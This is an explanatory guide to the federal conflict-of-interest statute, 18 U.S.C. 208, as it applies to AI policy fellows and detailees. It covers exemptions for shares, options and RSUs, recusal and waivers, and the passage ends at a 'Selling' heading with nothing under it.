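# The federal conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. 208) and AI policy fellows and detailees

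## Which fellows the law covers and what it forbids

Section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, enacted in 1962, is the main criminal law on financial conflicts of interest in the US executive branch. The US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes and interprets the branch's ethics rules. According to its summary page, *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), an executive branch employee may not take a personal and substantial part in a particular government matter that will affect the employee's own finances or those of certain people with whom the employee has outside ties.

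The law matters for AI policy because agencies get some of their AI expertise through fellowships and other temporary placements. Some fellows have worked at AI companies and still own shares in them. Others are detailees, who work in an agency while remaining employees of a home organisation such as a university. In either case, the fellow's office may handle matters that affect the company or home organisation.

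Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company, keeps some of its shares and joins the Department of Commerce for a year as a fellow. Her supervisor asks her to help negotiate an agreement for the government to test the company's next model before release. If the agreement would affect the value of her shares, and she has neither an exemption nor a waiver, she commits a crime by taking the assignment. This is true even if her advice is good or costs the company money. Section 208 would not apply to her if the same fellowship had placed her with a Senate committee.

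### The elements of section 208(a)

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers officers and employees of the executive branch and independent agencies, and the staff of Federal Reserve banks and the District of Columbia. It expressly includes special government employees, whom an agency engages for at most 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay.

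For the prohibition to apply, a covered employee must also participate "personally and substantially" in the matter in an official capacity. The statute lists decision, approval, disapproval, recommendation, advice and investigation as ways of participating. Advice matters most for fellows, who seldom sign anything. OGE's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (eCFR, 2026) define personal participation as direct participation, including active supervision of a subordinate who does the work. Participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not determine the outcome. A single act at a critical step can be enough, but a series of peripheral tasks may not be. OGE's *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (Code of Federal Regulations, part 2640, 2009) illustrates the lower limit with a personnel specialist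 who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating. She may still tell the investigators whether the agency has room to hire more staff for the case, because that question is peripheral to it.

The matter must be a "particular matter", meaning government business focused on specific persons or on a discrete and identifiable class of persons. Most of the difficulty in AI work is in deciding whether a matter fits this definition, which the last part of this section discusses.

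Knowledge of the financial interest is a separate element. The prohibition applies only where, "to his knowledge", the employee or someone on the statute's list has an interest in the matter. A fellow who works on an AI company's contract without knowing that her husband has bought shares in the company does not violate section 208(a), but she has to stop once she learns of the shares.

In part 2640, a financial interest means the potential for gain or loss as a result of government action on the matter. The regulations also require the matter to have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest, a test that the statute does not spell out. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss. It need not be immediate, but it is not direct if it depends on speculative or unrelated events or comes only through the general economy. An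 effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will occur. Its size need not be known, and the eCFR describes the dollar amount as "immaterial". The prohibition therefore covers small holdings unless one of OGE's exemptions applies.

Two OGE examples show when the causal link between a matter and an employee's financial interest is too weak to disqualify the employee. In both, an employee of the National Institutes of Health and a spouse own most of a small computer company. If the company bids for a library search system, the employee cannot help evaluate the bids. If only a competitor bids, the employee may take part, because any effect on the company would be "at most indirect and speculative". By the same reasoning, a fellow with shares in one AI developer could ordinarily work on a testing agreement with another. This reasoning is weaker in a market with few frontier developers,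 where a large government award to one may clearly hurt another. Shares in a parent company can also disqualify a fellow from a matter in which its subsidiary is the named party. For example, a fellow who holds Alphabet stock could be disqualified from working on an agreement with Google DeepMind.

### Whose interests count as the fellow's own

Section 208 treats the financial interests of the following as if they belonged to the employee:

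- a spouse
- a minor child
- a general partner (in the business sense)
- an organisation that the employee serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- a person or organisation with whom the employee is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about future employment.

Section 208 does not list adult children, parents, unmarried partners or former employers. These ties can still matter under the impartiality rule (5 CFR 2635.502), which is non-criminal and covers matters in which a reasonable person would question an employee's impartiality.

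The statute also does not impute the interests of a spouse's employer to the fellow, only the spouse's own. In OGE's example, a Food and Drug Administration employee's spouse works on salary for a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The spouse owns no stock in the company, and the decision will not affect the spouse's pay or job, so section 208 does not require the FDA employee's recusal, though the impartiality rule still applies. If the spouse owned stock in the company, section 208 would normally require recusal. Pay at AI companies often includes equity, so a fellow married to someone at a frontier developer will more often be in this second situation.

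For detailees, the fourth entry matters most. A detailee remains an employee of the home organisation, so its financial interests count as the detailee's for as long as the detail lasts. In an example from Part 2640, a university researcher sits on a federal advisory committee, and a medical company has hired the university to help develop a dialysis device. The researcher may evaluate the same company's heart device, because that review will not affect the university's contract, but may not evaluate the dialysis device, because the contract requires the university to do any further testing that the committee's review makes necessary. A computer science professor on detail whose university has a research contract with an AI company would similarly need to distinguish matters that affect the contract from the company's other business.

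Many nonprofit employers active in AI policy spend money arguing for particular rules. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Financial Interests of Nonprofit Organizations* (2006) that a nonprofit does not acquire a financial interest in a matter solely by spending money to advocate a position on it. A detailee from a think tank that campaigns for AI licensing is therefore not disqualified from working on a licensing rule on that ground alone. A grant application from the same think tank is treated differently. In an OGE example, an Education Department employee who sits unpaid on a charity's board must stay out of the review of the charity's grant application.

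### Routes into government

A single fellowship programme can place some people in positions that section 208 covers and others in positions it does not. Horizon, a nonprofit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, offers three tracks: executive branch, Congress and think tank (Horizon 2026). Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. Horizon funds placements of one to two years at salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Senate committees and the personal offices of House members. In a 2026 job advertisement, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35 in that year's cohort. Foundations and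 individual donors fund Horizon, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs, and it reports taking no money from governments or corporations.

TechCongress works only with the legislature. Its fellows choose a placement with a member of Congress or a committee, report to a senior staffer there, and do similar work to other congressional staff. TechCongress's *Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* describes the mid-career programme, which ran placements from January through December 2026 on an annual stipend of $96,750. A companion programme, the *Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, takes technologists with two to six years of experience. TechCongress accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no single funder supplies more than 20% of its budget.

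What decides the question is the legal route into the host office, which the fellow can find in the assignment agreement or appointment letter.

| Route | Position during the placement | Section 208 |
|---|---|---|
| IPA detail | Remains an employee of the home organisation while working in the agency | Applies |
| IPA appointment | Holds a temporary agency appointment | Applies |
| Special government employee | Serves the agency for at most 130 days in any 365 | Applies |
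| Ordinary term appointment | Works as an agency employee for a fixed period | Applies |
| Congressional office | Works for a member or committee | Does not apply |
| Think tank | Works for a private organisation | Does not apply |

The first two rows refer to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets agencies borrow people from eligible outside organisations for up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. Under 5 U.S.C. 3374, the borrowed person may take a temporary appointment or come on detail. An appointee counts as an agency employee for nearly all purposes, with exceptions for retirement, life insurance and health benefits. A detailee may stay on the home organisation's payroll, but section 3374(c)(2) deems detailees agency employees for a list of federal laws that includes section 208. Without that provision, a detailee could argue that section 208 did not apply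 because it covers government employees. Section 3374 refers to state and local government staff, but the IPA also covers people from universities and other organisations, and the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) defines "employee" to include IPA detailees from outside government.

A university's financial interests may also create a conflict for an appointee who has taken leave from it. If the employment continues during the leave, the university is still an employer. If the employment has ended but the appointee has agreed to return, the provision on future employment probably applies.

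A fellow who serves for 130 days or less, about six months of five-day weeks, can qualify as a special government employee. Some conflict rules are lighter for this group. For example, section 209's ban on outside salary for government work does not cover them, but section 208(a) applies to them in the same words as to everyone else. The deeming provision in section 3374 does not mention special government employees, so a fellow on a short detail should ask the agency's ethics official to settle the classification before the work begins.

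Section 3371 of the U.S. Code allows only certain employers to send people under the IPA: universities, state, local and tribal governments, associations of such governments or of their officials, federally funded research and development centres, and some nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational, development or related services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. For-profit AI companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, fit none of these categories. *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, a page from the Office of Personnel Management (the government's central personnel agency) archived in 2004, adds that the person must first have held a career position with the sender for at least 90 days. Under that rule, a nonprofit could not hire an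 engineer from an AI company and lend her to an agency a week later.

Congress has written separate laws for assigning company staff to agencies. One of them, the U.S. Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations*, dates from 2002, and an agency would need to confirm that it can still start new assignments under it. Another, in a note in the U.S. Code, sets up a Defense Department exchange with assignments of three months to a year, which can be extended by up to another year. No assignment under it may begin after December 31, 2026. Both laws let the company keep paying its employee, and both apply section 208. An engineer assigned from an AI developer must therefore stay out of every particular matter with a direct and predictable effect on the developer, even if the engineer owns no shares in it.

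Section 208 does not cover congressional offices because it applies only to the executive branch and the few other bodies it names. The IPA does not change this. Its definition of a federal agency includes some legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and the Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies". But Members' personal offices and congressional committees are not on the list, and they do not much resemble the agencies that are. Even an IPA detail to the Library of Congress would not seem to trigger section 208, because the detailee becomes, for legal purposes, an employee of a body whose own staff the statute does not cover. Fellows in Congress are instead subject to House or Senate rules.

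People in two groups may not realize that conflict-of-interest laws can apply to them. An executive branch employee detailed to a Senate committee remains subject to the conflict laws in title 18, even after the committee's ethical standards replace the executive branch's conduct rules. A think tank fellow who joins a federal advisory committee may become a special government employee and so come under section 208 for that work.

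### Which AI work is a particular matter

Section 208 covers two kinds of "particular matter" under OGE's regulations. Matters involving specific parties include contracts, grants and investigations. Matters of general applicability, such as a rule for one industry, affect a discrete class without naming anyone. Broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group is not a particular matter, so a fellow may work on it whatever she owns.

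The examples in the Code of Federal Regulations predate modern AI policy but apply to it fairly well. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for all US employers is not. Advice from the President's economic advisers on policies for growth is not one either. Like the growth advice, a government-wide AI strategy that deals with research, jobs, education and public services is not a particular matter, and guidance for every employer that uses AI in hiring most likely isn't either.

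A rule for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, is a particular matter like the meat-packing rule, though it covers fewer companies. The engineer from the opening example could not help draft it while she held her shares, unless an exemption or waiver applied, because compliance costs would fall directly on her former employer. The class need not be small. OGE treats safety standards for trucks on interstate highways as a particular matter, though many businesses run trucks, so a rule for all AI developers, including start-ups, would probably qualify too. The testing agreement with one named company and an agency's purchase of a chatbot are clearly particular matters because each is a transaction between identified parties.

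A large document that is not a particular matter can still contain one. In OGE's example, a proposal to overhaul the whole health care system is not a particular matter because it affects everyone, but a section that caps prescription drug prices is, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. A fellow could therefore help write a national AI strategy but have to recuse themselves from a chapter on subsidies for companies that train frontier models.

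Export controls on advanced AI chips are harder to classify. OGE's closest example concerns an invasion of a US ally. The general response to the invasion is not a particular matter, because it draws on political, military, diplomatic and economic interests across society, but a decision to close a particular pipeline in the war zone is a particular matter. Debate over whether to restrict a rival state's access to computing power looks like the general response. But a control has to specify products, and once officials start choosing a performance threshold that only a few companies' chips exceed, the work is much closer to the pipeline decision. An exporter's application for a licence is a matter involving specific parties. A fellow with shares in a chip designer could begin a project lawfully and come to violate the statute over several meetings, with no formal step to mark the change.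 It is prudent to treat the choice of threshold as a particular matter and to ask the ethics official before that discussion starts.

If she owns shares in an AI developer instead, the difficult question is causation. Chip controls may help a US developer by slowing its foreign competitors, but that gain depends on how those competitors respond and what customers then do, so OGE would probably consider it too speculative. A control that also restricted the export of trained models would regulate the developer itself and so affect her shares directly.

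## Shares, options and unvested stock in AI companies

A fellow with a financial interest in a matter can still work on it if one of OGE's exemptions covers the holding. Section 208(b)(2) lets OGE exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an employee's integrity (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026). The fellow doesn't need permission to rely on an exemption. Whether a holding is exempt depends on its form as well as its size. A fellow who owns $14,000 of listed shares in an AI company may be free to work on the company's contract, but one who holds an option worth $500 on the same shares is not.

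### The exemptions and their limits

The exemptions for shares in 5 CFR 2640.202 apply only to publicly traded securities. The regulations define "security" as common or preferred stock, corporate bonds, municipal securities, long-term federal securities and limited partnership interests, but do not list options. To count as publicly traded, stock must be registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and trade on a US exchange such as Nasdaq. Separate exemptions for investment funds are in 5 CFR 2640.201.

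| Type of matter | Holding | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific parties | Listed shares in the parties | $15,000 in all |
| Specific parties | Listed shares in affected companies that are not parties | $25,000 in all affected companies, counting any shares in the parties |
| General applicability | Listed shares in affected companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |
| Any particular matter | Funds concentrated in the affected sector | $50,000 in all |
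| Any particular matter | Diversified funds | None |

The limits apply to the combined market value of what the fellow, her spouse and her minor children own. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created the exemptions for sector funds and for companies that are not parties to the matter.

Some agencies forbid their staff to own certain assets, and none of these exemptions covers an asset held in violation of such a rule. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank regulator's employee buys $2,000 of bank stock against the agency's rules and cannot rely on the $15,000 exemption. A fellow should therefore check for an agency rule before working out whether a holding is under an exemption's dollar limit.

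### Listed shares

An effect on the company is enough to disqualify a shareholder, even if the share price does not move, according to the guide to assets in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024). A contract too small to affect Alphabet's share price can therefore disqualify an Alphabet shareholder.

A fellow whose office is negotiating a contract with Google, an Alphabet subsidiary, may work on the contract if she owns $12,000 of Alphabet shares and has no other affected holding. If she owns $18,000, she may not, and the whole holding counts against her, not just the $3,000 above the $15,000 limit. The same applies if she owns $12,000 and her husband owns $6,000.

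Now suppose she has $12,000 of Alphabet shares and $10,000 of Microsoft shares, and the Google contract would replace a service Microsoft sells to the agency. Microsoft is not a party to the contract but would clearly lose from it. Her total is $22,000, within the $25,000 limit, so she may take part. With $14,000 of Microsoft shares, her total would be $26,000 and she would have to stay out.

The limits are higher for matters of general applicability. A fellow with $20,000 of Alphabet shares and $20,000 of Microsoft shares could help draft a rule for frontier developers, though she could not work on a contract with either company. If she also had $15,000 of Meta shares, her total would be $55,000 and she could not work on the rule, even though no single holding exceeded $25,000.

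Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014), an employee who owns listed shares in a company may take part in deciding whether to hire someone from that company. This exemption has no dollar limit and may be useful in an office that recruits from AI companies.

### Which AI developers are listed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

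A company's shares become eligible for the exemptions as soon as they are listed. On November 18, a fellow who owned a single Anthropic share would have needed a waiver to work on a rule for frontier developers. The next day, she could have worked on it without a waiver while owning up to $25,000 of Anthropic shares, provided her other affected holdings were small enough.

A fellow whose holding is close to a limit has to watch the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and were trading at around $95 that afternoon, CBS News reported. A holding of 150 shares was worth $16,725 at the opening price, too much for work on an Anthropic contract, but had fallen below the limit by the afternoon, to about $14,250.

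A listing helps people with large holdings less. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day. Someone with 1,000 shares worth $95 each could have reduced their holding from $95,000 to $85,500, which is still far above every limit.

Companies' stakes in one another can also widen a conflict. Dina put Amazon's share of Anthropic at nearly 15% and Google's at about 14%. At the first day's prices, Google's stake was worth more than $200 billion. OGE's guidance on subsidiaries does not cover minority stakes. But a contract that benefits Anthropic also benefits its part-owners, and the size of the effect does not matter. A cautious ethics official would treat Alphabet as an affected non-party in an Anthropic contract and apply the $25,000 limit to a fellow's Alphabet shares.

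### Private shares

Private shares never qualify for the securities exemptions, "regardless of their value", according to the Office of Government Ethics. Foreign shares that trade only abroad do not qualify either. A fellow with $3,000 of OpenAI shares therefore may not help draft the rule for frontier developers, while a colleague with $20,000 of Anthropic shares may. One likely reason is that private shares have no daily market price to compare with a limit. Private shares are also harder to sell, so a fellow who holds them may need an exemption more because there are fewer other ways to resolve the conflict.

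### Options and restricted stock units

Many people at AI companies receive part of their pay as options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. An RSU is a company's promise to deliver shares once the holder meets conditions, usually a period of service. An award vests when the holder has earned the right to keep it after leaving the company.

The Office of Government Ethics, in its 2024 guide to corporate employment, treats stock options and unvested stock as disqualifying from the day the employee receives them, even before the options vest. Neither counts as a "security" or as ownership of the underlying stock, so the exemptions for securities do not apply, even if the company is publicly traded.

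Exercising an option can change whether a fellow is disqualified. If she uses a vested option to buy $12,000 of Alphabet shares, she holds listed shares within the $15,000 limit and may work on the Google contract. Exercising an OpenAI option doesn't help, because the shares she receives are private. Shares that a listed company delivers when RSUs vest may also qualify, but unvested RSUs remain disqualifying.

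Most employees forfeit unvested RSUs when they resign, and a forfeited award no longer creates a conflict. If the engineer who joins the Department of Commerce forfeits 400 unvested RSUs and keeps 600 shares, she has to address only the shares.

A spouse's awards count as the fellow's own. Suppose a fellow's husband works at OpenAI and has RSUs that will become about $8,000 of shares over two years. Once she knows about them, she may not work on a testing agreement with OpenAI or on the rule for frontier developers. No exemption covers RSUs, however little they are worth. Her husband probably cannot sell them before they vest, so she would have to recuse herself or get a waiver. If OpenAI went public during her fellowship, the unvested RSUs would still disqualify her.

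### Investment funds

Diversified mutual funds are the simplest holding, because a fellow may own any amount and work on any matter affecting the companies in the fund. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a fund is diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on a single industry, business or foreign country, or on the bonds of a single state. The test is the policy in the prospectus, so a fund that tracks the S&P 500 qualifies even though a large part of its money is in a few technology companies.

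A fund that concentrates on AI is a sector fund, and a fellow may hold up to $50,000 in such funds and still work on matters affecting the AI companies they own shares in. A fellow with $60,000 in one may not work on the frontier-developer rule if the fund owns shares in companies that the rule would affect, but she could sell $10,000 of it and then take part. Splitting the fund with her husband would not help, because their holdings count together. The limit does not apply when the affected company is outside the fund's sector. If the AI fund also owned shares in an electricity supplier, the fellow could work on a matter affecting that supplier however much she had in the fund.

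The limit applies to the combined value of funds that concentrate on the same sector. It is less clear whether an AI fund and a semiconductor fund count as the same sector, so a fellow with $30,000 in each should ask the ethics official before relying on the exemption.

These exemptions cover only funds registered under the Investment Company Act of 1940, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Use OGE Confidential Financial Disclosure Resources this Filing Season* (2026). Venture capital funds are normally unregistered, so a fellow who has invested in one has to find out which AI start-ups it owns and consider whether each creates a conflict of interest.

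### Keeping unvested stock while on leave

US Tech Force, an Office of Personnel Management (OPM) programme, brings technologists into agencies for one or two years, and some of them take unpaid leave from technology companies rather than resign. More than 20 companies have joined, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. People on leave may keep their restricted stock units (RSUs), which continue to vest while they work for the government.

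Continued vesting raises a question under section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, which is also a criminal statute and applies to both the payer and the recipient. On March 3, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* that such vesting does not, on its face, violate the section.

The opinion concerns a hypothetical employee of a large listed company. In December 2024 the company awards him RSUs that vest quarterly over three years, on the sole condition that he remains its employee. In January 2026 he takes leave from the company to work at a federal agency for a year. About a third of the award will vest during that year.

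Section 209 forbids the payment only if it has an "intentional, direct link" to the government work. The Office of Legal Counsel found no such link because the company had fixed the amount and timetable before the government job came up, and the RSUs would have vested in the same way if he had kept working at the company or taken another kind of leave. The office compared the arrangement to its 1976 advice on White House Fellows, whose companies could count the fellowship year towards seniority and so towards longer holidays later. It admitted that RSUs were "a closer question" than holidays.

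The conclusion depends on several facts about the company and the recruit:

- The company awarded the RSUs in the ordinary course of business, before the government job was in view. New awards during the government service could break the law.
- The company confirms that it does not intend to pay for government work.
- Employees who take leave for other reasons also keep vesting. The evidence is strongest if the company has already granted leave for other jobs, such as teaching.
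- People on government leave get no better benefits than others on comparable leave. Health insurance offered only to those in government could be a problem.
- The company makes any discretionary awards before it starts deciding whom to nominate.
- The recruit stays out of matters affecting the company.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion treats time-based options the same way as RSUs. But the office did not consider start-ups or the pay of top executives, and it assumed that recruits would work on discrete technology projects and not make policy. An AI policy fellow on leave from OpenAI would differ from the opinion's hypothetical employee because OpenAI is not publicly traded and the fellow's job is policy. The opinion does not settle such a fellow's case, but it might still help, because the office gives recusal a lot of weight.

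Kupor (2026), OPM's director, defended the result as common sense in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*. He argued that nearly everyone the government would want to recruit from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. He said the opinion binds the executive branch and that OPM would use it for further exchange programmes.

The critics Nextgov/FCW interviewed worried mostly about divided loyalty. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked whether recruits would steer government decisions towards their employers. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" there. He doubted that recusal would be easy and thought the danger lay in section 208.

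Kupor's argument is persuasive on section 209, since a payment fixed in 2024 is hard to describe as a reward for work that nobody had yet discussed. It does not address Painter's objection, because OPM had asked the Justice Department to assume that recusal would resolve any conflict under section 208. OPM also told the Office of Legal Counsel that the typical recruit would be young and on a standard pay package, but a spokesperson later told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably apply mainly to the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies.

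### How section 208 applies to people on leave

These recruits' RSUs are a disqualifying interest under Section 208, and no exemption covers them. The hypothetical employee in the opinion is also "formally still employed" by his company, so its interests count as his own. To avoid disqualification, he would have to give up the RSUs and resign, with no arrangement to return.

Unpaid leave probably does not end the imputation of an employer's interests to the employee. The Code of Federal Regulations has an exemption that lets people on leave from universities work on matters of general applicability that affect the university only as one of a class, and they would not need it if leave ended the imputation. People on leave from companies have no equivalent exemption. The dollar limits on shares do not help them either, because those limits apply to securities that the employee or family owns,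 not to an employer's interests.

The resulting recusal is broad for AI work. An Nvidia engineer on leave could build software for a benefits agency, but she could not help choose the chips for a government data centre if Nvidia was bidding, or help draft a rule for chip designers. One of Tech Force's aims is to deploy AI in government, so recruits from a company that sells AI models may have to stay out of much of the work the government wanted them for.

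### Accelerated vesting and the two-year recusal

A company can also let a departing employee's RSUs vest early so that she can sell the shares before she starts government work. This removes the conflict under section 208 but can create two others.

If a company accelerates a former employee's vesting after she joins the government, the acceleration may count as illegal outside pay under section 209. Acceleration worth more than $10,000, whether before or after she joins, may also be an extraordinary payment under 5 CFR 2635.503, which the Office of Government Ethics now calls a "covered payment". If it is, for two years she must stay out of any matter in which the company is a party.

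Ethics officials first check whether the company was following an existing plan that treats people entering government no better than anyone else. It can also help if the company has accelerated awards for other people. The Office of Legal Counsel once approved an accelerated award partly because the company had done the same for former employees who were dividing property in a divorce. But under section 2635.503, past practice does not count if it contradicts the company's written plan.

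Suppose the engineer bound for the Department of Commerce has 400 unvested RSUs in a listed developer, worth $95 each. The developer makes an exception and vests them early because she is taking the government job, and she sells the shares for $38,000 before her first day. If she has no other interest in the developer, section 208 no longer disqualifies her, and she may help draft the frontier-developer rule. But 2635.503 bars her from negotiating the agreement to test the developer's next model for two years, which is longer than her fellowship. That bar would not apply if the developer's plan had already promised early vesting to everyone who left.

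Early payment of a vested award is safer, because the employee already has a right to the money and the company changes only the date. If the payment comes much earlier than planned or is very large, ethics officials should consider whether the company ought to reduce it to its present value.

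## Disclosure, recusal, waivers and selling

If no exemption covers a fellow's holding, she can stay out of the affected work, ask for a waiver or get rid of the holding. She decides with the agency's ethics official, who usually learns what she owns from a disclosure form.

### Disclosure and advice

Senior employees file a public report, OGE Form 278e. This requirement covers positions above GS-15, the top grade of the government's main pay scale, and positions outside that scale with basic pay of at least 120% of the lowest GS-15 rate (a little over $150,000 in 2026). People who serve 60 days or fewer in a calendar year are exempt. Most fellows are more junior and file a confidential report, OGE Form 450, if their duties involve contracts, grants, regulation or other decisions with a substantial economic effect on outside organisations. Special government employees generally file Form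 450 too, unless their position requires the public report.

IPA detailees follow the same rules, but a detailee on a university's payroll has no federal grade. The agency has to work out the position's equivalent level, so a well-paid professor should ask which disclosure form applies before the detail begins.

New employees have 30 days to file either form. Section 208 applies from the first day, so a fellow who waits for the deadline could break the law before anyone has reviewed her holdings. The forms may also give the reviewing official too little information to apply the exemptions for listed shares, which depend on value. Filers do not report what an asset is worth on Form 450. On Form 278e they report a range, and one of the ranges runs from $15,001 to $50,000, so the official cannot tell whether a holding in that range is under the $25,000 limit for work on a rule affecting a whole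 industry.

Under OGE's standards of conduct, an agency may not discipline an employee for breaking those standards if she disclosed all the relevant facts to an ethics official and relied in good faith on the official's advice. Section 208 is a criminal statute, so the Justice Department can still bring charges, although it may consider her reliance on the advice when deciding whether to prosecute. The ethics official is not her lawyer, so their conversations are not privileged, and the official must report evidence of a crime. A fellow who thinks she may already have broken the law should speak to her own lawyer before she speaks to the ethics official.

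### Recusal

Recusal costs nothing and can start at once. The fellow stops working on the matter and tells whoever assigns her work. OGE's rules do not usually require a written statement, but she must provide one if her supervisor or an ethics official asks for it, or if she has to show OGE that she has complied with an ethics agreement. She should write one anyway, because colleagues who don't know about the recusal will keep sending her work on the matter.

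A useful recusal statement lists the companies, describes the kinds of matter the employee must avoid and identifies who will handle them instead. Many offices also appoint a screener, who checks incoming assignments and meeting invitations against the list. The engineer at the Department of Commerce would need the screener to catch both the testing agreement with her former employer and any draft rule for frontier developers, even if the rule doesn't name the company. She should leave the room when either comes up, since a single remark can count as advice.

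Recusal works well if the conflict affects only a small part of the job. A fellow with shares in one chip designer could probably recuse herself and still do her job in an office that studies AI in schools. But in an office of ten people who test frontier models, a fellow with private shares in a frontier developer would have little left to do after recusing herself. An agency may order an employee to sell an asset if the recusal would cover matters "so central or critical" to her duties that she could not properly do the job. It normally allows her no more than 90 days to sell, and she stays recused until the sale is complete.

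### Waivers

A waiver under section 208(b)(1) lets a named employee work on a matter despite the conflict. She must first disclose the interest and the matter to the official responsible for her appointment. That official must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably compromise the integrity of her work. She needs the waiver before she takes part, because a later one does not excuse what she has already done.

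OGE's regulation, 5 CFR 2640.301, lists what the official may consider:

- the type of interest, and whose it is
- how much the employee stands to gain or lose, if that is known
- the value of the whole holding and its size relative to the person's other assets
- the importance of her role and how much discretion she has
- the sensitivity of the matter, the need for her services, and whether a change in her duties would reduce the problem.

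The official who grants a waiver should consult the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) beforehand where practicable and must send it a copy of the waiver, but OGE has no veto. The agency must also give a copy to any member of the public who asks, though it may withhold information exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

Ethics officials can reasonably disagree about waivers for IPA detailees, because the conflict often comes from the home organisation's finances rather than the detailee's own. A rule that slightly raises costs at every university is unlikely to change a professor's salary, which supports a waiver. But her university pays her and expects her back, and it may have far more money at stake than she owns. The agency also has to decide who can sign the waiver, because the statute gives that decision to the official responsible for the employee's appointment, and a detailee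 has no appointment in the usual sense. A cautious agency might waive the conflict for rules that affect all universities but keep her out of any grant or contract involving her own.

Under section 208(b)(3), the appointing official can waive the restriction for a special government employee on a federal advisory committee by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. A large interest can qualify if the committee badly needs the person's expertise, whereas section 208(b)(1) requires the interest itself to be insubstantial.

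### The Sacks waivers

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served as an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures. On March 5, 2025, White House counsel David Warrington waived his conflicts in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. The waiver let Sacks help shape rules for the whole crypto industry, but it did not cover a contract or investigation involving one of his companies.

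The White House had used a similar limit before. Its list of waivers (White House, 2023) includes one for Andrew Slavitt, a temporary adviser on COVID-19. The waiver let him work on matters affecting several investment companies in which he had an interest, unless those companies were parties to the matter or represented a party.

Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the waiver's reasoning in a letter to OGE (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House accepted that Sacks's work could change the value of his remaining stakes in private crypto-related companies, but concluded that these stakes, worth less than 3.8% of his total investment assets, were too small a share to affect his integrity.

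The White House posted a memo on his AI holdings in June 2025. According to Axios (2025), the memo said he was selling his interests in companies such as xAI and Meta.

Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, according to NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings*. In her letter, Warren put his personal share at $85 million or more. Much of what remained was in private companies and hard to sell. A government that wants advice from active technology investors will find few who own nothing in the industry.

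Critics focused on how much Sacks kept. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in AI-linked technology companies. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. The crypto waiver stated that the White House had consulted OGE but that the decision was the White House's. Warren wrote that it was unclear whether OGE had supported the waiver, and asked whether the consultation came before or after the president fired OGE's director. *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called for his resignation.

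The 3.8% figure is weak support for the crypto waiver. If Sacks had $500 million in investments, 3.8% would be $19 million, whereas for a fellow with $500,000 it would be $19,000. OGE's factors include the amount at stake and the employee's role as well as relative size, and Sacks was the president's chief adviser on the industry. His full disclosure report was not public, so outsiders could not check the percentage or convert it to dollars. The waiver's restriction to industry-wide matters limited him less than it would most employees, because industry-wide policy was his main job.

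His status as a special government employee also drew objections. In a September 2025 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2025) noted that any day on which such an employee does more than trivial work counts towards the 130-day limit, even without pay. A part-time fellow who answers work emails every evening could use up her days much faster than she expects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks left the post in March 2026 after his term ran out and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Special government employees on such an advisory committee can seek waivers under the easier test in section 208(b)(3).

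### Selling

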